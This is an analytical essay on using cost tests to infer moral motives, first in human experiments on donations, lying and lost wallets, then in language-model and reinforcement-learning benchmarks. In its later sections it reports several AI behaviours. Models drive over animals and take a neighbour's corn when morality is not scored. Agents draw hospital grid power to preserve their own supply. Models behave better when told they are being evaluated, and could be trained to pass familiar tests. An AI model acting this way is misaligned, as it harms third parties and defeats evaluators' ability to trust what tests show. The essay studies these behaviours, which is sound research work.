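An ordinary cost test, where the probability π is 1, measures w·s + a, where w·s is a participant's concern for the people she helps. If π falls to 0.1, her break point rises by 9a while w·s stays the same, so dividing the rise by 9 gives an estimate of a.

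However, the motive need not be a sense of duty. A person can also enjoy thinking of herself as generous, and a 1% chance of paying lets her do so at little expected cost. Lönnqvist and colleagues likewise found that people chose differently when a choice was inconsequential than when it affected their payoffs, and they took this as evidence of hypocrisy. Chen and Schonger reply that self-image differs from duty, because economists usually model it as an investment that pays off later and depends on comparisons with others. The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments don't separate the two motives, because a participant whose envelope is shredded still knows what number she wrote.

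A lack of change in behaviour is even harder to interpret, because a selfish person, a pure altruist and a pure deontologist should all give the same amount at every probability. A donor who cares only about the patients would therefore show no shift, so the method cannot detect a moral motive of the *de re* kind.

### A small lie at five prices

In *Preferences for Truthfulness* (2013), Gibson, Tanner and Wagner varied how much money people lost by being honest. They asked 261 students at the University of Zurich to act as a chief executive announcing a company's earnings. The true figure was 31 cents a share, but the market expected 35, and announcing 35 was legal. A student who announced 35 received 1.50 Swiss francs. The payment for announcing 31 varied, so honesty cost between nothing and 1.20 francs, a little over a dollar at the time. The "market" was a computer, so students had no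 reason to worry that a lie would hurt investors.

| Cost of telling the truth (francs) | Students who told the truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.30 | 52% |
| 0.60 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 23% |
| 1.20 | 21% |

The researchers wanted to know whether people come in two types, those who never lie and those who lie whenever it pays. If so, the share telling the truth should have been the same at every price above zero, but it fell from 52% to 21%. Assuming that each student switched at most once, about 30% switched at a price below 0.30 francs, roughly another 30% switched between 0.30 and 1.20, and about a fifth never switched.

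Each student also filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6, about how far they regarded truthfulness as a protected value, one they would refuse to trade for other things. Students with higher scores told the truth more often, and raising the cost of honesty reduced their truthfulness less. But even at a score of 6, the effect of cost in the fitted statistical model was about a quarter of its size at a score of 0.

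Some features of the experiment may have made students look more sensitive to cost than they are. Each student answered for all five prices, which may have suggested that the price ought to matter. Chen and Schonger avoided this by giving each person only one probability. The students were also playing a role, and 18% announced the false figure even when it earned them nothing extra, perhaps because they thought a chief executive would. If so, Sie's question comes up again, since a student who thinks managing earnings is part of the job may not think honesty requires announcing 31.

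### When a larger temptation makes little difference

Other experiments have found that raising the stakes hardly changes how honest people are. According to *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2016), economists assumed for decades that people would misreport private information whenever they gained by it. The final version of the paper, by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019), combines 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In the typical study, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for some numbers than for others. The experimenter never learns what each person rolled but can compare a group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

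To compare studies, researchers put each group's average report on a scale where 0 means the group earned what honest reporting would have earned and 1 means everyone claimed the top prize. Suppose people report a die roll and receive a dollar for each spot, except that a six pays nothing. Honest people would average $2.50 and complete liars $5. The average score across the studies was about 0.23, or about $3.08 with this die, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

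The top prize ranged from a few cents to about $50, yet the average score hardly changed with it. This seems to conflict with the Zurich results, but the experiments differ. Gibson and colleagues knew the true figure and asked each student about several prices, while most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis are between different people in different studies. A die also lets participants choose among several lies, and more participants claimed the second-highest prize than would be expected by chance, perhaps because claiming the highest looked too suspicious.

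This modest lying suggests that some participants wanted to look honest. Abeler and colleagues tested many theories against the data and concluded that the best explanations combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

A flat response to the size of the prize seems at first to be just what a moral motive predicts. But a concern for self-image predicts it too. Suppose that a person lies only if the gain g is greater than what lying costs her:

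g > m + i(g)

Here m is her moral objection to lying and i(g) is the damage to her self-image. She can dismiss a lie for 50 cents as trivial more easily than a lie for $50. If the damage grows as fast as the gain, she will be as honest at $50 as at 50 cents, however small m is. Her moral objection could also grow, since taking $50 dishonestly is worse than taking 50 cents. In either case, she would keep telling the truth when an experimenter raised the prize, and the experimenter would not know which motive kept her honest.

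### Wallets with and without money

For the field experiment in *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, theatre, hotel, police station or similar place, said he had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see its contents without opening it. It held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's e-mail address. Some wallets also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency.

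The researchers recorded whether the employee contacted the owner. On average, 40% did so when the wallet held no money and 51% when it did. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15, 46% of employees reported a wallet without money, 61% one with $13.45 and 72% one with $94.15. Neither the members of the public nor the academic economists surveyed had predicted an increase.

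If the price of honesty is the cash that an employee gives up, the elasticity between the two larger amounts is

ln(72/61) / ln(94.15/13.45) = 0.09

The figure is positive, so honesty became more common as it became more expensive. A purely self-interested person wouldn't behave this way, but it isn't clear that the result should count as passing a cost test, because the private cost and the moral stakes rose together, as they did with the electric shocks. When a wallet holds more money, an employee gives up more by returning it, and the owner is also worse off if it isn't returned.

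To separate concern for the owner from other motives, the researchers left the key out of some wallets. A key is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else, so including it increases the owner's loss without increasing what an employee gives up by returning the wallet. In the same three countries, employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is good evidence of concern for the owner.

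The money probably also influenced employees through their self-image. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. An employee who ignores a wallet containing only a shopping list has just been lazy, but one who keeps a wallet with $94.15 in it has stolen, and he would rather not think of himself as a thief. This could explain the higher rate whether or not he cares about the owner, although he may also avoid stealing because it is wrong.

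Sending an e-mail is an imperfect measure of honesty. For *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. Many employees had kept a wallet safe for its owner without writing to anyone, and in the original experiment they would have been recorded as not returning it. Employees may also ignore a wallet without money because its contents don't seem worth the time it takes to write to a stranger, so the low rate for such wallets may partly reflect unwillingness to make the effort.

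### How the question changes the price

If people persist partly to protect their image, the price a researcher records may depend on how the researcher asks. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues tested this in the Bonn experiment, where participants chose between money and a donation expected to save a life. Some participants made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others went through the list of 21 amounts from €0 to €200. The decision at €100 looks the same in both cases, so the method should not have changed the choices of people who cared only about the money and the patients.

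When choices were anonymous, people were more likely to donate instead of taking €100 if that was the only amount they considered than if it was one of several on a price list. When participants had to announce their decisions to a committee, the price list produced more donations. The researchers' model had predicted this reversal.

This happens because the two methods let people show different things about themselves. Someone who takes the money in answer to the single question looks no different from a person who would have taken €5. On the list, she can refuse every amount up to €90 before accepting €100, which shows that she cares a good deal even though she takes the money. People are therefore more likely to refuse the money under the single question when only a little of their image is at stake. But in front of a committee, someone using the list can refuse even €200 and appear unwilling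 to sell a life at any price, which she cannot show with the single question.

The gesture may also cost much less than it seems. In a price list, the experimenter usually picks one row at random and carries out only that decision. With 21 equally likely rows, a participant who refuses €200 in the last one gives up about €9.50 on average, yet the committee hears her turn down €200. Chen and Schonger studied this situation, with an implementation probability of about 5%. They warn that random selection can make people look more prosocial than they would be if every decision counted, and that higher stakes would not remove the bias if the cause is a sense of duty. The auction in which people refused to disown their beliefs had the same weakness.

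A price list is also the most convenient way to find an individual's break point, because it asks one person about many prices. It is safer to offer each person one price, in private, and to carry out every decision. An experimenter who did this at €50, €100 and €200 would need three groups of people. She could plot how quickly donations fall as the price rises, but she would not learn any individual's break point.

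## Tests on artificial agents

A person who works through a price list sees all the prices, which can change what each choice reveals about her. An experimenter can reset a computer program before each choice, and so learn how the same agent responds to each price without showing it the others. The experimenter can also build an agent with a motive of known strength and check whether a cost test detects it.

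### Fruit across a desert

Mao and colleagues made such a check in the 2023 experiment that introduced the cost test in its present form. In their simulated world, red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. A tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit, but it sees every fruit as red. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from a shrub, so it needs help. The tall agent can tell which fruit the short agent wants only by seeing it try and fail to pick one. The researchers counted one act of help each time the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped that fruit, and the short agent ate it.

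Distance set the private cost. The yellow fruit grew at the top of the world and the red fruit at the bottom, with a desert in between where there was nothing to eat. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent lost by going to help. (Since it could digest yellow fruit too, it could in principle have crossed once and stayed, so the width is only a rough measure of what each act of help cost.)

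The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards actions that bring it more reward. Both received reward for eating fruit they could digest, but the tall agent lost some whenever it was ahead:

r′ = r − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

Here r is the tall agent's reward from eating at that moment, and each R is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. At every step the total keeps 97.5% of its old value and adds any new reward. β sets the size of the penalty, which is zero when the tall agent is level or behind.

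The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. In training, the desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide. The test used every even width from 0 to 20, so every width except 0 was new, and some were greater than any in training. The agents no longer learned during the test, but they had a memory and could adjust to the world they were in. As the desert widened, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

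### What the experiment checked

The researchers had built the motive into the agents, so they were checking the test itself, much as one checks a new scale with known weights. The test ranked the three agents in the right order, but there was only one agent for each value of β, so chance differences in training may have contributed to the result.

The three agents' weights also varied only how strongly they disliked being ahead. None of the agents had a separate private reward for helping, unlike volunteer B at the charity kitchen. An agent that earned a point for every fruit it dropped next to the short agent might have crossed a wider desert than A. The experiment is evidence that the test can rank agents by the strength of one motive, but it did not include a case where the test had to distinguish that motive from a desire for private reward.

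Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition because they had not run the neutral control. Without it, they could not rule out that Agent A kept crossing the desert out of general inflexibility. If the short agent disappeared, the tall agent's actions would have no moral significance, but they doubted that their tall agents would pass such a control by understanding this and acting differently.

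There is also a question about whether disliking being ahead amounts to concern for the other agent. Suppose that a fruit is worth 1 point and the tall agent stays ahead. Eating one more fruit raises its running total by 1, then 0.975, then 0.975², and so on, which adds up to 40. For agent A, the fruit is therefore worth

1 − 0.75 × 40 = −29

Even for agent C it is worth −9. Training usually gives later rewards less weight, which would make both figures smaller. The tall agent loses by eating while it is ahead. It can fix this by feeding the short agent, but also by going hungry. When the short agent is level or ahead, the formula gives the tall agent no reason to help, however hungry the short agent is.

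A fair division can be part of what makes an act right, so an agent that cared about equal shares for their own sake would have a moral motive. But the formula fits an instrumental motive just as well, because an agent might feed its partner only so that it could eat without a penalty. A better formula for concern would add some of the short agent's reward to the tall agent's, regardless of which agent had more.

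### Nine language models on a farm

A language model's dispositions come from its training, so an experimenter has to infer its concern for others and can't set it by choosing a value for β. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the job of bringing in a corn harvest with two tractors. When something blocked the route, the autopilot stopped and the model could drive over the obstacle, swerve around it, usually for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture altogether for much more. Each decision went to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier decisions.

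Some obstacles were animals, which the model could flatten without losing fuel. The same was true of hay bales, so they show whether a model uses extra fuel to avoid hitting things in general. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, so the rocks show whether a model interpreted the fuel rules correctly.

Each model played 30 shifts under each of two briefings. In the morality briefing, the researchers told it that they would score its team on crops delivered, teamwork, and "whether you conduct yourself as a moral agent". The neutral briefing left out morality, and neither briefing mentioned animals.

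| Model | Animals driven over, morality briefing | Animals driven over, neutral briefing | Hay bales driven over, morality briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
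| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so inability to work the controls doesn't explain any of the animal deaths. This is weaker evidence that the models cared about fuel, since the briefing included advice to steer around rocks.

Under the morality briefing, six models spared animals far more often than bales when swerving required the same sacrifice, so they weren't simply swerving to avoid every obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, swerved around nearly everything, and its messages to the other driver were about avoiding damage. Its record contains no evidence that it valued a pig more than a bale.

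In about 22% of encounters, swerving took no extra fuel. Some models still drove over animals in these cases, apparently from indifference rather than cruelty. A driver who cares a little about an animal might still kill it to save fuel, but one who kills it when swerving takes no extra fuel either hasn't thought about it or doesn't care.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and all of them killed boars more often than pigs. If the distinction didn't affect the models' choices, all nine differences would go in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. Concern for suffering wouldn't explain why the models killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farm's property, though they acknowledge that the models may have treated some wild animals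 as pests.

### The price of going around

The researchers then varied the fuel needed to swerve from 1 to 8 units for six of the models. They stopped at 8 because above 10, a model would lose less fuel by hitting a rock than by avoiding it. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% when swerving took 1 unit to 38.7% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's showed no clear change. The other three models had higher kill rates at 8 units than at 1, but their rates sometimes fell as swerving took more fuel. No model reached a break point.

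As with Ann and Ben, the elasticities are misleading without the base rates. The elasticity of killing was above 1 for Terra and about 0.5 for Sonnet, but Terra had killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters at the standard price. The elasticity of sparing was −0.026 for Terra and about −0.2 for Sonnet, calculated from Sonnet's rates at 2 and 8 fuel. Terra still spared about 95% of animals at the highest price.

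This part of the experiment varied the cost to the driver but not how much good swerving did. Adding a second animal behind the first would have been easy. If a model swerved more readily for two animals than for one, that would be some evidence of concern for animals, which a swerving rate that stays the same as the cost rises can't provide.

### Taking morality off the score sheet

The neutral briefing comes close to a devaluation test. Under the morality briefing, good conduct could earn the team a better score. The neutral briefing removed that reward, and the kill rate rose to at least 84.6% for every reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before answering) with comparable results. DeepSeek V3.1's output discussed whether it ought to avoid a pig, but concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig" because the briefing mentioned no penalty. Volunteer B might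 have reasoned the same way about the kitchen after the date had left.

But the researchers had also removed a request to behave as a moral agent should. Under the first briefing, a model may have spared animals to score well, or because the briefing reminded it to think about right and wrong. Brazilek and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. A third briefing could help separate the two by keeping the request to act morally while scoring only the crops and the teamwork.

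Even when the briefing included morality, models often needed to reason before they acted on it. Turning reasoning off raised Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%.

The morality briefing also had no significant effect on theft. Under both briefings, all the models took corn from the neighbour's field, which was quicker to harvest. They chose a field from a list that labelled the neighbour's crops, and were not asked whether they wanted to steal. In the test with animals, by contrast, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose between killing and paying. Stating the price of a good action may be part of why a model treats the choice as a moral one.

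### Rivals, partners and a hospital's power

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) used a framework named MoralSim to test nine earlier models in two repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. The researchers presented each game either neutrally or with one of three moral stories, about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution.

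The moral stories made every model more cooperative. GPT-4o's average score for moral behaviour rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, and Qwen-3-235B's from 0% to 7.9%. GPT-4o mini scored highest with a moral story, at 76.3%. All nine models scored lower when a poor payoff could end the game early.

Some models also responded to what the other player did. In the privacy story, two companies share a market. If there are 100 new users, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. A company that respects privacy gives up 25 users if its rival also respects it, but only 5 if its rival doesn't. A model that cared about users and weighed this loss should be more willing to respect privacy when its rival doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed its opponent most closely, matched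 the other player's previous move about 76% of the time across the moral stories. That looks more like reciprocity than a response to the size of the loss, and users gain nothing when a second company violates their privacy.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) set up a test in which an agent risked its own survival by doing right. Four copies of a model each had to keep a power supply going for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a grid. The researchers warned them in the prompt that the grid supplied human hospitals and homes. Under scarcity, all four could survive if each took a fair share of the battery. In the two easier conditions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

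Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Qwen-2.5-72B used it an average of 19.7 times per game when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when power was scarce, out of at most 52 chances. Since Qwen used the grid so often even when it would have lost nothing by abstaining, the increase under scarcity can't be the failure of a strong moral motive.

Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with scarcity. Mohammadi and Yavari call the other six principled, but that doesn't follow, because a model that takes power from hospitals equally often at every level of scarcity would also show no change.

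GPT-4o mini was the most moral of the nine models in MoralSim but the most lethal of the nine in the farm test. Perhaps it responds to a story about a contract but not to a pig in the road. Still, using either set of results to judge how much it cares about others in general would have led to a poor prediction of the other set.

### Punishing unfairness at any price

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people. Each participant saw how one player had divided 30 points with another, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The researchers tested 1,017 people. They then had four models play the same rounds, giving each model the age, gender and personality scores of every person, for a total of 4,068 simulated participants.

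People punished more when the division was less fair, and less when punishing cost more. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment generally depended less on the cost. On a scale where a negative number means that punishment fell as its cost rose, people averaged −0.29, o3-mini −0.23, DeepSeek-R1 −0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 −0.09. GPT-3.5 scored +0.14 because it punished more when punishing cost more.

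A test that rewarded insensitivity to cost would rank GPT-3.5 first, which is absurd. The models also responded little to the moral stakes. They were much more likely to punish a 16–14 split than an equal one, but hardly more likely to punish a 20–10 split than a 16–14 one. It is also doubtful that punishment was right in the milder cases, since it took all 16 points from someone who had kept one point more than half.

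### Estimating preferences from choices

The economist Daniel Chen, who studied donations in sealed envelopes with Schonger, has since worked with others on estimating a language model's preferences. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play three games that 112 people had played in an earlier study. They then looked for the preferences that best fitted its choices. Their formula for what a player values starts with the player's own payoff and adds three adjustments:

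- α, a penalty for having less than the other player;
- β, a penalty for having more;
- κ, the weight on what the player would earn if both players acted as she does.

The penalty β works much like the one Mao and colleagues built into their tall agents, but here the researchers had to estimate it from behaviour. It was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. GPT-4o had a lower α than people (0.04 versus 0.16) and a lower κ (0.05 versus 0.10).

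Lu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Four versions of the prisoner's dilemma suggest why. The first player has cooperated, and the second can either cooperate too or take 90 points and leave the first with 10. Ignoring κ, the second player should cooperate if β is greater than the points she gives up by cooperating divided by 80, the gap between the two players' points if she defects.

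| If both cooperate | Points the second player gives up | β needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o runs that cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 each | 45 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 55 each | 35 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 65 each | 25 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 75 each | 15 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |

A β of 0.61 is high enough for cooperation in every row. GPT-4o's flat responses could therefore come from a dislike of being ahead that outweighed all of these temptations, or from a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible". Lu and colleagues think such a rule may be the explanation. A greater temptation would help to decide between the two. If the choice were between 30 points each and a split of 100 to 10, cooperation would require a β of at least 0.78, so a player with a β of 0.61 should defect.

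The estimates are also unstable. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe the same project but give GPT-4o's α as 0.18, close to the human value, and find that κ could be zero. Lu and colleagues warn that their figures summarise the model's behaviour but don't recover its true preferences.

### Paying to protect another agent

In a test of more recent models, Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, separated the good an action does from the agent's share of it. Two agents each face a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a cost k and giving up 0.35 points that it could have earned on its own task. In one version, a script played the partner and made sure that paying would always work. The information was then worth 1 point to the two agents together, and the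 agent that paid received a share α of it. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty in the previous study.) The agent gains by paying only if

α > 0.35 + k

Changing α changes the private reward but not the total good, so a model with only an instrumental motive should stop paying when α falls below this threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly that, never paying just below the threshold and always paying just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of the cases where it would lose by paying, and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, paid in 97.9%. All three answered correctly when asked which choice earned more. In their explanations, Opus and Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

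This is the pattern one would expect from a moral motive. But when two copies of the same model played each other without a script, Fable 5 was the first to stop paying for the information as k rose. It gave up the task for the information in 55.6% of cases when there was no further charge, but in only 5.6% when k was 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still paid in 98.9% of cases at 0.15, and its rate fell to 4.4% only at 0.40. Success in this version depended on both agents, so Fable may have had less reason to expect paying to help. Even so, the models rank in opposite orders in the two versions.

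### Whether a model has anything to lose

Pressing a lever all day tires a rat, and donating €100 leaves a person with less money, but it is less obvious what a language model loses when it uses fuel in a game.

On the farm, the tractors never ran out of fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra killed the fewest animals and brought in the most of its own crops, so sparing animals didn't stop it from doing well at the job. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that a model couldn't tell, when choosing, whether it would need the fuel later. A model that guessed correctly that it had plenty would ignore the extra fuel needed to spare animals, and its flat curve would reflect good planning.

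In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o made much the same choices whether they told it that a point was worth $0.50 or $5,000, though it never received any money. This doesn't prove that it gave money no weight, because the change multiplied both players' payoffs by the same amount, and an agent that weighs the two payoffs in a fixed ratio should choose the same way at any scale. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may punish so rigidly because they have no "real stakes", but their human participants had very little at stake either, since nine points were worth 0.09 yuan, about a penny.

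A practical answer is to call something a cost to an agent if the agent avoids it when nothing else is at stake. An experimenter could offer the tractor two empty routes and check whether the model reliably takes the one that uses less fuel. By this standard the game points were a cost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave up points or refused to depending on small differences in its own total. The standard doesn't require the model to feel anything. It also fits the tall agent in the fruit experiment. The reward that agent missed in the desert had no further effect on it by the time of the test, but training had shaped it to avoid such losses.

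It may also be unclear who bears the cost. A model that works for a company spends the company's fuel and money. An employee who cared about animals might still hesitate to spend her employer's money on them without asking. A model may likewise stop sparing animals as the price rises because it is careful with other people's property, which is also a moral consideration.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for something inside models that might work like pain. In 25 open models, they found a pattern of activity that distinguished descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. They then strengthened this pattern in some of the models and offered them buttons to press. If the pattern worked like pain, a model might be expected to do harm to make it stop. The altered models chose harmful buttons, such as one that deleted a user's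 photos, in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally. But they did so even when no relief was promised, and when one of them had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it picked the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the change mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm. Strengthening the pattern would therefore be a poor choice of private cost for a test of moral motives, since, like Jean's exhaustion, it may remove the ability to do right instead of giving the model a reason not to.

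### A few lines about steering

Brazilek and colleagues discovered by accident that their results depended heavily on the prompt. Their briefing included a section of four points about driving, which was left over from an earlier version of the game and didn't mention animals. When they removed it, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 4%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length in its place had no effect, so the length of the prompt was not the cause, and no single point accounted for the difference. Gemini's reasoning mentioned morality in 65% of its encounters with animals when the section was included and 94% when it was removed.

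By contrast, Backmann and colleagues reworded two of their scenarios in three ways each, and the moral scores of the two models they tested changed by only 1.8 points on average. So the exact wording may matter less than what else the prompt brings to the model's attention. In Mohammadi and Yavari's test, the model Qwen took power from the hospitals in 60% of its turns under scarcity. When they followed each offence with messages describing a strong sense of guilt, the figure fell to 13%.

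Circumstances change people's behaviour too, as the mirror in Batson's laboratory did. But Sonnet's kill rate on the farm was about six times as high with the driving instructions as without them, even though sparing the animals required the same sacrifice. A curve of the model's choices against the size of the sacrifice, measured under one prompt, describes the model in that situation. To learn how the model behaves in general, an experimenter would have to repeat the test under many different prompts and report how much the curves vary.

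### When the model knows it is a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to impress its observers. Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the farm was an evaluation and that researchers were recording what the drivers did. Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%, while Haiku 4.5's fell only from 7.5% to 5.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers said they were scoring the treatment of animals, the rates fell to 0.6% and 0.4%.

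The last result suggests that neither model had already guessed that the test was about the animals, since a model that had would presumably have spared nearly all of them from the start. But it also shows that both models could have spared almost every animal and did so only when it counted towards their score.

Chen and colleagues consider whether a company might train a model to recognise well-known games and play them fairly. They think an evaluator could catch this, because the model would play fairly whatever the payoffs. This is a problem for cost tests, in which continuing to play fairly as the sacrifice grows is supposed to count in the agent's favour. A model trained to pass would look just like one that cares a great deal about fairness. The evaluator could try to tell them apart by varying how much good the fair choice does, since a memorised response should not change with that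 either.

### Whether a trained disposition is a motive

A concern that comes from training can be a moral motive, just as one that comes from evolution or upbringing can. So if a model spares animals because its developers trained it to, the motive may still be the model's own rather than the developers'.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, suggest a test of whether an agent has made its designer's goal its own. The agent should keep to the goal without a current instruction, even when it loses something by doing so, and should revise the goal in response to reasons. On the farm, the reasoning models mostly failed to keep to the goal, because they stopped sparing animals when nobody had asked them to be moral. Fable 5 did better when it sacrificed its own interest to protect a scripted partner, though it gave up quickly when it played another copy of itself.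 None of these experiments tested whether the agent would revise its goal in response to reasons. An experimenter could do so by telling the driver that the animal ahead is a plastic decoy, which a model that cares about animals should be willing to drive over.

Training rewards a model for what it does, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that learned to protect others and a model that learned to do whatever its evaluators seem to want could both score well in training. They would behave differently only when the evaluators seemed to want something other than protecting others, or had no apparent preference. The neutral briefing was such a situation, and most of the models behaved like the one that learned to follow its evaluators.

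### How far to trust the curves

What models write about morality is a poor guide to what they do, which is the best argument for testing them with choices where doing right requires a sacrifice. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that models judge how harmful an action is much as people do, but many still choose the harmful option when it serves their assigned goal. Others avoid harm so broadly that they become ineffective, which a neutral control would detect. Brazilek and colleagues mention earlier work by Jotautaitė and others in which models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals. On the farm in Brazilek and colleagues' own test, where sparing an animal usually took extra fuel, the wild animals died more often. The two studies used different categories of animal, but the models' answers alone would not have led anyone to expect this result.

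The best argument against inferring motives from the curves is that the results so far are inconsistent. GPT-4o mini, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 each look caring or careless depending on the game or the briefing. This could mean that the models have no stable moral motives, or that they have narrow ones that some prompts don't engage. Either way, a single curve is good evidence of how a model will act in very similar circumstances but weak evidence of its motives.

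Language models would also be the easiest subjects to test properly, because the experimenter can create as many fresh copies as the design needs. In the farm scenario, for example, one could combine four fuel prices with one or five animals in the road, and with conduct towards animals scored or unscored, for a total of 16 conditions. Running 30 shifts with each of 20 different briefings in every condition would take 9,600 shifts per model. Rats, toddlers and students could not complete that many trials, and they would remember their earlier choices.
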